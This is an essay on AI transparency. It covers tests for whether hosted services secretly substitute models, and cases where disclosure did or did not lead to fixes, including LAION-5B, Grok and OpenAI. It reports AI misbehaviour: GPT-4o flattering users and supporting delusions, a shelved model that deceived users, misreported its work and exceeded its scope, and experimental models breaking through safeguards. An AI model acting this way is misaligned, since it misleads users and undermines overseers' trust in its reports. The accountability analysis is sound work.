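People who download a model's weights can confirm which model they are running by comparing the file's hash with the one the developer published. Without this check, they could run an altered copy that an attacker has circulated under the original name. Most people instead use a hosted service, where they see only the model's name.

Even the developer may present one version and publish another. In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its high place on LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The version that ranked second was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. Meta's announcement mentioned this, but LMArena said the company should have made it clearer. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena added it. Users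 had already noticed that the two versions wrote quite differently, which they could do only because Meta had published the weights.

Many companies also sell access to open-weight models that someone else developed, and *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) studies how a model sold under one name reaches customers through different infrastructure. Hosts can save money by storing the weights with fewer digits, known as *quantization*, which uses less memory and computing time but loses some accuracy. They can also save money by sending some customers' requests to a cheaper model.

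Gao, Liang and Guestrin looked for such differences in the summer of 2024 (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024). They collected answers from 31 services that offered four of Meta's Llama models and from the weights Meta had published, then tested whether the two sets could have come from the same source. The test measures whether answers within each set resemble one another more than they resemble answers in the other set. Eleven of the services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights.

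That is about a third, but those hosts were not necessarily cheating, since a host might have quantized the model and said so. The result does show that people who studied Meta's weights could not assume their findings applied to every service offering Llama.

### Testing which model a service runs

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how well customers could detect a substitution if the host tried to hide it. The simplest approach is to ask the model what it is, which they defeated with a system prompt telling other companies' models that they were Llama. They also trained programs to recognise models by their style. Such programs can tell different companies' models apart about 98% of the time, but theirs did no better than chance at separating original models from quantized copies.

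Standard tests of ability were not much better at detecting a substituted model. On a widely used exam, a large Llama model scored 78.2% and its quantized copy 77.8%. Gao and colleagues' method could detect quantization in the larger models but lost almost all its power when the host used the quantized copy for only a fifth of requests. A dishonest host could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

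Some services report the probability the model gave to each piece of its answer, so an auditor can compare these probabilities with those from the published weights. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest test that needs no special hardware. However, the probabilities vary slightly between machines, and a host can stop reporting them.

TokenRhythm Technologies has since developed a test for partial substitution that uses only the text of the answers. As *API-TAIL* (2026) describes, the auditor sends 200 varied requests and runs the claimed model's published weights on a separate computer to see how surprising that model would find each answer. Surprise here is the same negative logarithm that serves as the error in pretraining, added up over the answer. The auditor then computes

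z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

where the expected surprise and standard deviation are what the claimed model's own probabilities predict. If an answer has a surprise of 70 when the model would expect 40, give or take 8, its score is 3.75.

Honest hosts can get high scores too, because they choose different settings. One important setting is the *temperature*, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. These choices tend to shift the scores of all the answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers with unusually high scores. The auditor therefore finds the temperature at which the scores average closest to zero, and counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a limit for this count, the auditor runs the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings and sees how high the count gets.

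In trials on 26 apparently honest services, the test wrongly flagged each one at most 6.9% of the time. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes of computing on one chip. The table gives the chance of catching a host that claimed to run Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B but secretly used another model for some requests.

| Substitute model | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
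|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows show the same older model from two different hosts. At a 10% substitution rate, the test usually caught the model when it came from one host but never when it came from the other, presumably because the hosts ran it with different settings. Doubling the number of requests to 400 did not fix the failure. The researchers simulated dishonest services by mixing real answers from two models, so the trials don't show how well the test would work against a host trying to evade it.

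Still, the check takes few resources and is fairly reliable, and it depends on publication. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights to calculate how surprising an answer is. Gao and colleagues' test also relied on answers from published weights. Neither test uses the training data or training code. Publishing the weights therefore helps auditors find out what a service is running far more than publishing the data and code does.

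### Checking closed models

Customers who buy a closed model through a reseller can check it without the weights by comparing its answers with those from a service they trust. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked models for one-word answers to prompts such as "name a random number between 1 and 100". Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each tends to repeat particular answers, which can serve as a fingerprint. Bruckner collected fingerprints for 165 models at an average cost of $0.21 each. With the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the test rejected the right model 7.3% of the time and accepted a wrong one 7.3% of the time. The test also found that one company's flagship model gave answers indistinguishable from those of an open-weight Qwen model.

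The risk to buyers seems real. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 services that resell closed models without documenting where their access comes from. But this kind of fingerprint can only show whether a reseller's model matches the developer's own service. If OpenAI or Anthropic changed the model behind its own service, there would be no independent copy to compare it with.

A developer could work with an auditor to fill that gap. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose that a trusted auditor give each model a secret set of favoured words. The model uses those words slightly more often in the short reasoning summaries that some services display, and the auditor can later check a summary for them. The check identifies the model that wrote the summary, but a company could still use a different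 model to write the answer.

### What the weights leave out

A service can run the same weights as the model that outsiders tested and still behave differently. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for services that write and run program code. It compared ordinary changes a host might make, such as adding a system prompt or switching off the model's reasoning, with changes to the weights, such as quantizing them or removing the model's refusals. On the paper's scale, three of the ordinary changes shifted the model's behaviour by 4.6 to 13.5, while the three models with altered weights differed from the original by 1.7 to 3.1.

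These figures describe how the models approached coding tasks. Removing a model's refusals would matter far more if someone asked it for help with a weapon. But the figures show that the settings around a model can change its everyday behaviour more than some changes to its weights do. They also explain why older tests often wrongly flag honest hosts. Three of the tests that Lu and colleagues tried, including Gao and colleagues', rejected the honest service every time it switched reasoning off. Lu and colleagues' own method avoids this by comparing a service with every setup the host is allowed to use, so someone must specify those setups first.

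If a system prompt made a chatbot play down a dangerous drug combination, a pharmacist who tested only the published weights would not detect the problem. An operator can publish its system prompt, as xAI does for Grok, but outsiders still need a way to check that it is the one in use.

The published model might give a dangerous answer that the hosted service's filter blocks, so a tester who downloaded the weights would think the service more dangerous than it is. The filter could also remove a warning that the model had written. Web search adds uncertainty, because the same model can give different answers when the pages it finds change.

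Operators can also change any of this without telling anyone. Cai and colleagues cite research that tracked shifts in ChatGPT's abilities over time, and Donaghy and colleagues point to an Anthropic help page about why the service switched models during a conversation with Claude Fable 5. So a test result applies to the service as it was on the day of the test. Zingg and colleagues suggest that a developer could let chosen inspectors check, without notice, whether it is still running the model it promised.

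Secure hardware could check the system more continuously, and it is much closer to being practical for running models than for training them. The chip signs a report identifying the weights and the serving software, which a user can compare with published hashes. When Cai and colleagues tried this with a small Llama model, total output fell by less than 3% when the service was handling 64 requests at once, though each answer took 16% longer to start. Users would need to inspect the serving software to understand what the report confirms, so publishing that code would help more here than publishing the training code. The host would also have to agree to provide these reports.

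A hospital that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers avoids most of these difficulties. It can confirm that it has the right weights, write its own system prompt and decide when to update. Its patients still face them, because they can't see what the hospital has added around the model.

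## Whether disclosure has led to changes in deployed systems

A hospital that runs its own copy of a model can start fixing a fault as soon as someone finds it, while people who use a company's chatbot have to wait for the company. Advocates of publication expect companies to act sooner when outsiders can examine what they have built. Testing this requires a record of what the developer published, who examined it, what they found, and what then changed in the deployed system. Few cases have such a complete record, and the best known of them does not involve text.

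### LAION-5B

Blankvoort calls LAION-5B a famous example of openness leading to oversight. It is an image dataset, not a language dataset, and consists of about 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with their captions. The nonprofit LAION published it so that researchers could study models trained on a known collection. Companies also used it, and ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* names the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney.

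David Thiel, the chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, started examining a public dataset in September 2023. According to Fortune (2023), another researcher had seen keywords in it that suggested it might contain images of child sexual abuse. That December, 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reported that Thiel had found 3,226 suspected cases and that outside experts had confirmed 1,008 of them.

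The confirmed cases amount to about one link in 5.8 million, so someone who opened a million links at random would have had roughly a one-in-six chance of finding one. The search worked because child protection groups keep hashes of known abuse images, and a computer can compare those hashes with billions of files.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December, the day before Stanford released its report. LAION (2024) admits that its own filters had missed the links. It also complains that Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months without warning LAION, which first heard of the findings from Bloomberg. It says it could have acted much earlier if Stanford had warned it.

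The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024. A 2023 study of data poisoning had already provided a hash for each image, so LAION could compare these with 16.2 million hashes from child protection groups in Britain and Canada, and with others from Thiel, without opening any images. It removed 2,236 matching links, more than half of which were probably dead by then. LAION also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported as possibly exposing children's private details. As a precaution, it removed about 65 million more links whose captions contained suspicious keywords and whose images an automated filter had rated as very likely unsafe.

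In this case publication worked as its advocates hope, because an outsider found a serious fault that LAION had missed, and LAION corrected it. But cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. LAION also could not clean the copies of the dataset that other people held, so it urged them to delete their copies or remove any entries missing from the new version.

Hendrix (2023) names Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had public weights, as one of the models trained on the dataset. The company Runway removed the weights from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024, eight months after Stanford's report, and described the removal as the planned retirement of old research models. Other people's copies stayed online.

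It has also become harder to tell which models were trained on the original data. LAION's Hugging Face page for part of the cleaned dataset lists several models called IDEFICS, which answer questions about pictures, as trained on it. But their files date from October 2023, ten months before the cleaned dataset existed, so they must have been trained on an earlier version. Someone relying on the page would not know to check whether the models were trained on any of the illegal images. They may not have been, since some links were probably dead when the developers collected the pictures.

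Thiel's count also doesn't show how much the images affected what the models could do. According to Fortune (2023), researchers had previously thought that image generators produced abusive pictures of children only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from innocent photographs of children. The discovery meant that models could also learn from images of abuse directly. A model trained on the list after the links were removed might still be able to produce abusive pictures by combining the other two kinds of material.

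### Grok's published instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began publishing system prompts after an embarrassment. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok, which answers questions on the social network X, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball salaries and cartoons, as CNBC Africa reported. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. It responded by putting Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and IT-Online quotes its promise that the public could review "every prompt change that we make to Grok". Most rivals disclosed less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) recorded that July that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published no system prompts for their leading models.

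Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added two instructions to Grok's public prompt. According to PolitiFact, these told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".

Outsiders looked to the published prompt to explain Grok's posts. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) on the day of the posts that Grok's apparent turn to the right had followed the change in its instructions. Willison, a developer, guessed on 10 July that the prompt's two new lines had caused the problem.

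If xAI's later account is right, they were reading the wrong text. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's statement. Late on 7 July, xAI had updated code that feeds into Grok's prompt, and the update restored a set of old instructions for 16 hours. xAI ran experiments, including *ablations*, in which engineers remove one part at a time and see whether the behaviour stops. It concluded that three passages had together led Grok to echo extremist posts. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

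Willison compared the statement with the prompts published on GitHub and found that the line about offending people appeared nowhere in their history, so the public could not have reviewed it, despite the promise in May. xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison urged it to publish each one automatically when it went into use. Automatic publication would have revealed the line only if it had also captured instructions that other code added to the prompt.

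The omission left outsiders with a plausible but apparently mistaken explanation, because the prompt they had looked complete and contained two suspicious lines. They also could not repeat xAI's ablations, since they lacked the text that xAI was removing.

Even the full prompt might have explained only part of what happened. Willison quotes another developer, Ian Bicking, who doubted that a small prompt change could make other companies' models express Nazi views. If Bicking is right, something in Grok's training made it unusually susceptible to such a change. The Decoder pointed out that xAI had said little about Grok's training data or alignment methods, so nobody outside the company could investigate this. xAI has since gone to court to fight a California law on disclosing training data.

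xAI paused Grok's replies on the evening of 8 July, removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt. The outcry over the posts seems to have been the main cause, since anyone on X could see them. Governments applied pressure too. A Turkish court restricted access to Grok's content after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan, according to eWeek. In Washington, a congressional task force asked xAI what checks it had added after the May incident, in a letter released as Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). The task force had to ask because the prompts on GitHub did not show who had to approve a change.

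xAI also temporarily removed one of the two lines that outsiders had suspected, which permitted Grok to be politically incorrect. The Decoder found that the line was gone from Grok 3's prompt but still in Grok 4's. On 15 July xAI restored a version with that permission. The whole exchange was public, but this evidently did not stop the company from doing what it wanted.

Publication was more useful for checking a smaller fix that same week. Users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question, though its prompt did not tell it to. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. The company added an instruction to answer from "independent analysis" rather than the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Users had found the fault in the searches Grok displayed, but the published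 prompt let them read the fix and test whether Grok followed it.

Old prompts also let reporters measure the effect of xAI's edits. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes an analysis in which reporters put 41 political questions from a research centre at the University of Chicago to Grok through its paid service for developers, using system prompts from different dates. By 11 July the edits had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A business version of Grok without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, which is good evidence that the prompts caused the shift.

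This was a better test than anyone could have run on most chatbots. It required a public record of old prompts and the ability to question the model, but no training data or training code. The record was incomplete for the 16 hours that mattered most, so the reporters could not fully recreate Grok as it was then.

### X's ranking code

X, which shares an owner with Grok, has twice published the software that chooses which posts people see. The software is not a language model in the ordinary sense, but it is relevant because the company released the code and withheld most of what the code had learned from users.

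The first release came in March 2023, when the company was still called Twitter. A trained model estimated how likely a user was to react to a post in each of several ways. The code then multiplied each probability by a fixed number and added up the results:

score = 0.5 × P(like) + 13.5 × P(reply) + 75 × P(reply that the author then engages with) − 369 × P(report) + …

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 2% chance of replying to it. The chance of a like adds 0.05 to the post's score, and the chance of a reply adds 0.27. People who read the code could see that Twitter had chosen to favour posts that start conversations, whether friendly or not, and could criticise that choice. They could not calculate a real post's score, because Twitter withheld the trained models and the records of user behaviour that the models relied on. They also could not tell how long the published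 numbers stayed in use.

Readers also noticed code that labelled posts according to whether the author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk. The company said it used the labels only to collect statistics, and soon deleted them. Publication clearly prompted the deletion, but outsiders could not tell from the code whether the company's explanation was true. If it was, deleting the labels did not change what anyone saw on the site.

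In January 2026 X released the code for a replacement system. A model based on Grok's design now predicts each reaction from the user's past behavior, and X said it had removed all the hand-written features that the old system used to describe posts and users. The code still showed that the system adds up weighted predictions, but X left out the weights, so researchers could learn how the parts fit together but very little about what the system rewards. They learned less from this release than from the first, partly because X withheld more and partly because the system's rules had moved from readable code into a trained model. Publishing a language model's code runs into the same difficulty, because the model's rules are also learned in training rather than written in the code.

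To find out how either system affected people's feeds, researchers would still have had to record the posts people were shown and compare them with another selection.

### Two changes at OpenAI

OpenAI has not published the training data or training code of its leading models, but it has changed or withheld two of them because of how they behaved.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users quickly found that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. According to VentureBeat (2025), it even supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

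OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the cause. During reinforcement learning, several signals score the model's answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while users score them 4 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.6. If each counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.5 to 6, and training will push the model towards flattery even though the individual scores haven't changed.

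OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and so did a trial of the new version with a small number of users. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and decided to rely on the good results, which it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI says that two days of monitoring, which included feedback from users, convinced it that something was wrong. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Public complaints clearly mattered, since users' reactions were part of what OpenAI was monitoring. They may also be why it explained as much as it did afterwards. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison (2025) found the first explanation thin but thought it notable that OpenAI had published one at all. Several journalists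 working on the story had already contacted him. OpenAI published a fuller account two days later.

Publishing the training code and data might not have prevented the episode. OpenAI's own staff had all of this material, tested each change separately and thought each was an improvement, but the trouble seems to have come from combining them. An outside reader might still have spotted the new thumbs-up signal and guessed that it would reward flattery. Publication would have been more useful afterwards, because outsiders could have removed the signal, repeated that stage of training and checked whether the flattery went away. Instead, they have only OpenAI's explanation, which the company described as an early assessment.

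OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception, as reasons to block a release, even when its other measurements looked good. In September 2026 it did so, cancelling the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due to go into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the model was less lazy than before but did not meet the bar for "staying within scope and authorization" or for how it told users about its work. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model went beyond what people had asked without checking back for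 directions.

In one respect this is the best outcome of all the cases, because internal tests found the faults before any customer ran into them. Outsiders played no visible part in finding them, and OpenAI did not name its first embedded assessors until seven weeks later. But the company was facing outside scrutiny over experimental models that had broken through safeguards, including one that got into an Australian health database, and its chief executive had called that month for slower development and stronger safety measures. A company under less scrutiny might have released the model anyway.

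The decision also shows that outsiders who rely on internal testing can't tell how far the model fell short of the standard, or whether OpenAI has released other models that only just met it.

### What prompted the changes

| Change | What seems to have prompted it | Did it depend on publication? |
|---|---|---|
| LAION withdrew and cleaned its dataset | An outside search, press attention, and the illegality of the images | Yes |
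| Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Unclear, since Runway called it planned retirement | Possibly |
| Twitter deleted its political labels | Readers of the code | Yes, though perhaps with no effect on feeds |
| xAI removed the old instructions behind the July posts | Public outcry and xAI's own experiments | No |
| xAI told Grok 4 not to rely on Musk's views | Users who watched its searches | No, but publication let people read the repair |
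| OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update | Users' complaints and internal monitoring | No |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | No |

The changes that clearly altered a service people used, at xAI and OpenAI, addressed faults that users could see without publication. Grok was praising Hitler, and ChatGPT was flattering its users. People using an image generator could not have seen the abuse images among LAION's links, and the public found out about them only because the list was open. Publication therefore seems to matter most for faults that a system's users would never notice, such as illegal or stolen material in the training data. Users may also fail to notice that a chatbot's medical advice is bad, but outsiders can test for that by asking it questions.

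Companies acted much faster when they controlled the running system. xAI stopped Grok's replies within a day, and OpenAI reduced ChatGPT's flattery with a new system prompt two days after completing the update that had increased it. Runway took eight months to remove one copy of a model that others had already saved. The difference is probably due partly to how urgent each company thought the problem was.

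Law played a smaller part than one might expect. It mattered most for LAION, which could hardly keep distributing links to illegal images once it knew about them, and that didn't require a special disclosure law. In the other cases, companies acted mainly to protect their products and reputations or to meet their own standards, and they could decide when they had done enough. Given that freedom, it is unsurprising that xAI restored the "politically incorrect" line.

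Seven changes at five organisations are far too few to show how often disclosure works, and they are not a fair sample because they are known from news coverage. If a company found abuse images in a private dataset, the public would probably never hear of it, whether or not the company deleted them, so the record understates what publication might expose at closed companies. The record also leaves out the many datasets and repositories that developers published and nobody examined, which makes publication look more effective than it is. Nobody knows which error is larger.

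LAION published image links, xAI published system prompts and X published ranking code, so lessons from these cases may not apply to a language model's training data. The closest example is the language model Olmo 3. Spiesberger and colleagues found test questions in its published training data, and Ai2's team corrected the error. The correction depended on the data being public, but a faulty benchmark is much easier to fix than a pattern in a model's answers, and far fewer people use Olmo than ChatGPT or Grok.

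## What developers gain and lose by publishing

The law requires developers to disclose only a little about their training data and code, so the public can examine mostly what developers choose to release. Developers have real reasons for secrecy, though showing the material to inspectors, publishing it late or publishing only part of it would address some of those concerns. Many companies profit from giving away their weights, but few would gain much from giving away their data.

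### Trade secrets and lead time

Publishing training data and code can save competitors money. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores AI companies on how much they disclose, quotes IBM's estimate that its small model Granite 3 cost $10 million. That includes $4 million for processing data, $2 million for finding good training settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run and $2 million for post-training. A competitor with IBM's finished data and settings could have avoided up to $6 million of this. A competitor would have saved less with the data and settings of Writer, which also sells AI to businesses, because computing accounted for about $6 million of the $7 million to $8 million Writer spent.

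The same material can also save other developers time. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020 and described many of its training settings, but kept the code private. By one rough estimate, having that code would have saved Meta about two weeks in building a similar model and EleutherAI about two months. Meta would have gained less because it had more engineers with more experience, while EleutherAI's contributors mostly worked on their model part-time. EleutherAI also lost about a month building a dataset because it had no suitable one.

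Mozilla reports that open-weight models now trail closed ones by about four months on average. Losing two weeks would erase an eighth of that lead, and losing two months would erase half. A leading company's most serious rivals are more like Meta than a group of volunteers, which suggests that publishing code would shorten its lead by weeks rather than months. But the estimate of time lost is old, and developers now rely more on reinforcement learning and on data they generate themselves. If those methods are harder to work out independently, the secrets are worth more today.

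Publishing late would protect most of a developer's lead. A company that released its data and code a year after a model came out would help competitors build a model they had probably already matched. It might still reveal filters and methods that it was using for its next model. The release would also be less useful to the public, because most customers would have switched to newer models by then. A pharmacist who wanted to know why a current chatbot plays down a dangerous drug combination would get material about the previous year's model.

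Trade secrets justify keeping code and training data from the public but not from a regulator, because inspectors under a duty of confidence could examine current code and data without giving them to competitors. Trade secrets are also a weak reason for refusing to describe training data in general terms, although xAI has used that reason in court to challenge a California law.

### Copyright

Published training data can be evidence in a lawsuit, and lawsuits can be very expensive. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, 150 times what IBM spent on Granite 3, to settle a case brought by authors over pirated copies of their books.

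Developers that keep their training data private can still be sued, as Anthropic and xAI have been. xAI earned no points in the transparency index for describing how it gets its data or what the data contains. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports that in November 2026 two publishers and a group of authors filed three lawsuits against the companies behind Grok, alleging that the companies pirated their books to train it.

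Secrecy makes such cases harder to prove, because plaintiffs have to rely on the company's own account of its data. When publishers sued Meta, the company identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it had used in training. At a hearing in September 2026, the judge said the likelihood of Meta having used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The judge's doubt does not establish that Meta used more, but the publishers could have counted the issues themselves if the data had been public.

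Careful developers who publish their training data are at a legal disadvantage to careless ones who don't. Suppose one developer removes nearly all copyrighted books from its data, misses 50, and publishes what remains. Another trains on a million pirated books and publishes nothing. The writers of the 50 books can quickly prove that their work was used, while those whose books were pirated may never find out. Zingg and colleagues say that methods for removing protected text are imperfect and that nobody knows whether courts will consider them sufficient. They also report that legal uncertainty has already reduced the amount of training data that developers publish. A government that adopts an open model may add to the developer's legal risk by drawing attention to the model.

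Giving authors a reliable way to check whether their work was used exposes a developer to legal claims, even if the data stays private. For example, a company could offer a search tool that lets people check whether a passage is in its training data. This would protect most of its trade secrets, but a novelist who found their work there could then sue.

How much sympathy a developer deserves depends on how it got its training data. A company that knowingly used pirated books has no right to hide that from the books' authors, but one that collected public web pages in good faith, in a country whose courts have not decided whether that is legal, has a better reason to be cautious. Clearer law would probably do more than any new disclosure format to get the second company to publish.

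### Personal data and suppliers' contracts

Keeping training data secret can protect people other than the developer. The data often includes web pages containing names, addresses and medical details, and some companies also train on what customers type into their products. If a chatbot company published those conversations, anyone could read what its users had asked about their illnesses or marriages. Removing names would help, but people often identify themselves in other ways.

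This is a good reason to withhold the conversations, but not to hide that the company used them. The transparency index includes questions about a company's five largest sources of such data and how the company tells users about that data. A company can answer both without revealing any conversations. An inspector could then check a sample to see whether the company had removed what it promised to.

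Contracts are another obstacle. Developers license text from news publishers and online platforms, and Zingg and colleagues think the owners are unlikely to let anyone publish it, since people could then read it for free. They also cite evidence that good proprietary data improves a model, so a developer that publishes all its training data may have to accept a weaker model. Some developers compromise by publishing most of their data, as Nvidia did with Nemotron 3.

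A developer whose contract forbids it to publish licensed articles may still be able to say whose articles they are. The press has reported many licensing deals, but IBM was the only one of 13 companies to disclose its licensed sources. Some contracts may require the developer to keep the deal itself secret. But Wan and colleagues generally gave credit to companies that clearly said a contract prevented them from answering, so contracts alone do not explain the low scores.

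### Why some developers publish anyway

Nvidia makes its money from chips, so it gains when more people build and use language models. It published the code for Megatron, an early language model, but not the weights. Publishing the code encouraged people to train models on Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia had also published the weights, some of them could have used Megatron instead of training their own model. Companies that adapt and run Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models also need chips.

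Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026. According to Amazon (2026), customers said that open weights put them in control of their AI, because they could run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. Amazon has other reasons too. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a report that the company had optimised Ergo for its own chips. Even the smallest version is a 626-gigabyte download, according to TrustList's *Ergo launch*, so many customers will find it easier to rent the model through Amazon's cloud service.

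Amazon also has less to lose by publishing than the leading developers do. On Amazon's private set of programming tasks, Ergo scored 65.4 and Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. A company with the best model can charge for exclusive access, while one that is behind may do better by giving its model away and selling services around it. Amazon says it kept the tasks out of Ergo's training data and therefore considers them the most objective measure of the model. Customers can't check that the tasks were kept out, because they would need both the tasks and the training data.

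Chinese developers have used open weights to win users. Mozilla found that in August 2026 eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. On 3 August DeepSeek overtook Google, which had led on OpenRouter for 51 weeks. On 16 August DeepSeek raised the price of its models' output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the previous price. OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI use, but the sequence fits a familiar strategy of attracting customers cheaply and charging them more later. Alibaba offers its newest Qwen models only through its own cloud service, which suggests that a company can lose interest in openness as its position improves.

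Governments and their suppliers have another reason to favor open weights. A country that relies on a foreign company's chatbot can lose access if the company or its government cuts it off. Downloading a model's weights removes that risk, although the country still needs chips to run them. France's Mistral, whose Large 4 has open weights, can offer this assurance to European customers who don't want to depend on American or Chinese suppliers.

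Zingg and colleagues distinguish control over an existing model from the capacity to build one. Access to the weights provides much of that control, while data and code help build capacity because engineers can learn from them how to train the next model themselves. Switzerland's Apertus is designed to provide both, and its developers publish far more than Mistral does.

Researchers also gain standing when others can reproduce and build on their work, and many prefer employers that allow this. Companies that wanted to recruit them therefore used to publish a good deal. Publishing still matters greatly to Ai2, because its success depends partly on how many outside studies use OLMo.

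| Developer and model | Likely gain from openness | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Nemotron 3 | Chip sales | Weights, training code, most data |
| Amazon, Ergo | Cloud and chip sales | Weights |
| Mistral, Large 4 | Customers who want a European supplier | Weights |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Users and influence | Weights |
| Ai2, OLMo | Research standing | Weights, training code, data |
| ETH Zurich and EPFL, Apertus | National independence, research standing | Weights, training code, most data |

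None of the developers in the table that publish training data depends mainly on selling access to a model. The others can get most of what they want by publishing only the weights. A customer who runs Ergo on Amazon's chips pays Amazon the same whether or not the training data is public. Commercial pressure therefore produces many open-weight models and few fully open ones. There is little reason to expect companies whose main product is the model to follow Ai2's example.

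### Open-washing

A developer can also gain from open-washing, which means appearing more open than it is. In the typical launch that Liesenfeld and Dingemanse describe, a company announces an "open source" model in a blog post, adds a table of impressive test scores and publishes no detailed account of the training. Meta called Llama 2 and Llama 3 open source when it released their weights, and Wired and Fortune repeated the description in headlines.

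Benchmark scores make a model announcement look like a scientific paper, but the company chooses which tests to show and nobody reviews the results. Calling a model "open" when only its weights are released also harms developers that publish their training data. If Meta can get the same praise for releasing weights alone, a smaller project has more trouble persuading funders to pay for the extra work and legal risk of releasing everything.

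The European Union's AI Act makes the open-source label more valuable. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documentation, including an account of training and testing, for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The Act exempts developers from these duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its design and use. They do not have to publish the training data, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a general summary of the training content.

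A company can therefore release its weights under a suitable licence, keep its data and training code private, and owe regulators less documentation than a company that releases nothing. In early 2024, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warned that the exemption in a draft of the Act would make open-source status very attractive and encourage companies to lobby for a weak definition. They compared the situation to fair-trade coffee, which began as a movement to help farmers and lost much of its force after large companies adopted the label and diluted its standards.

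The exemption does not apply to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, which are generally the most capable ones. Its purpose is reasonable, since a university or a small nonprofit may not have the staff to prepare extensive documentation. But it is a mistake to tie the exemption to the licence and the weights when the missing documentation mostly concerns training. A rule that relaxed the duty only for developers that published their training data and code, or described them in equal detail, would reward the kind of openness that can replace documentation.

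Some companies have become more careful with the term "open source". Amazon calls Ergo an open-weight model, and it released the weights under its own licence, not a standard open-source one. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) argues that policymakers and users need to learn the difference between the two. If they do, companies will gain less by calling open-weight models open source.

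### Disclosure is declining

Companies can score up to 100 points on the transparency index for disclosing how they build, test and distribute their main models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

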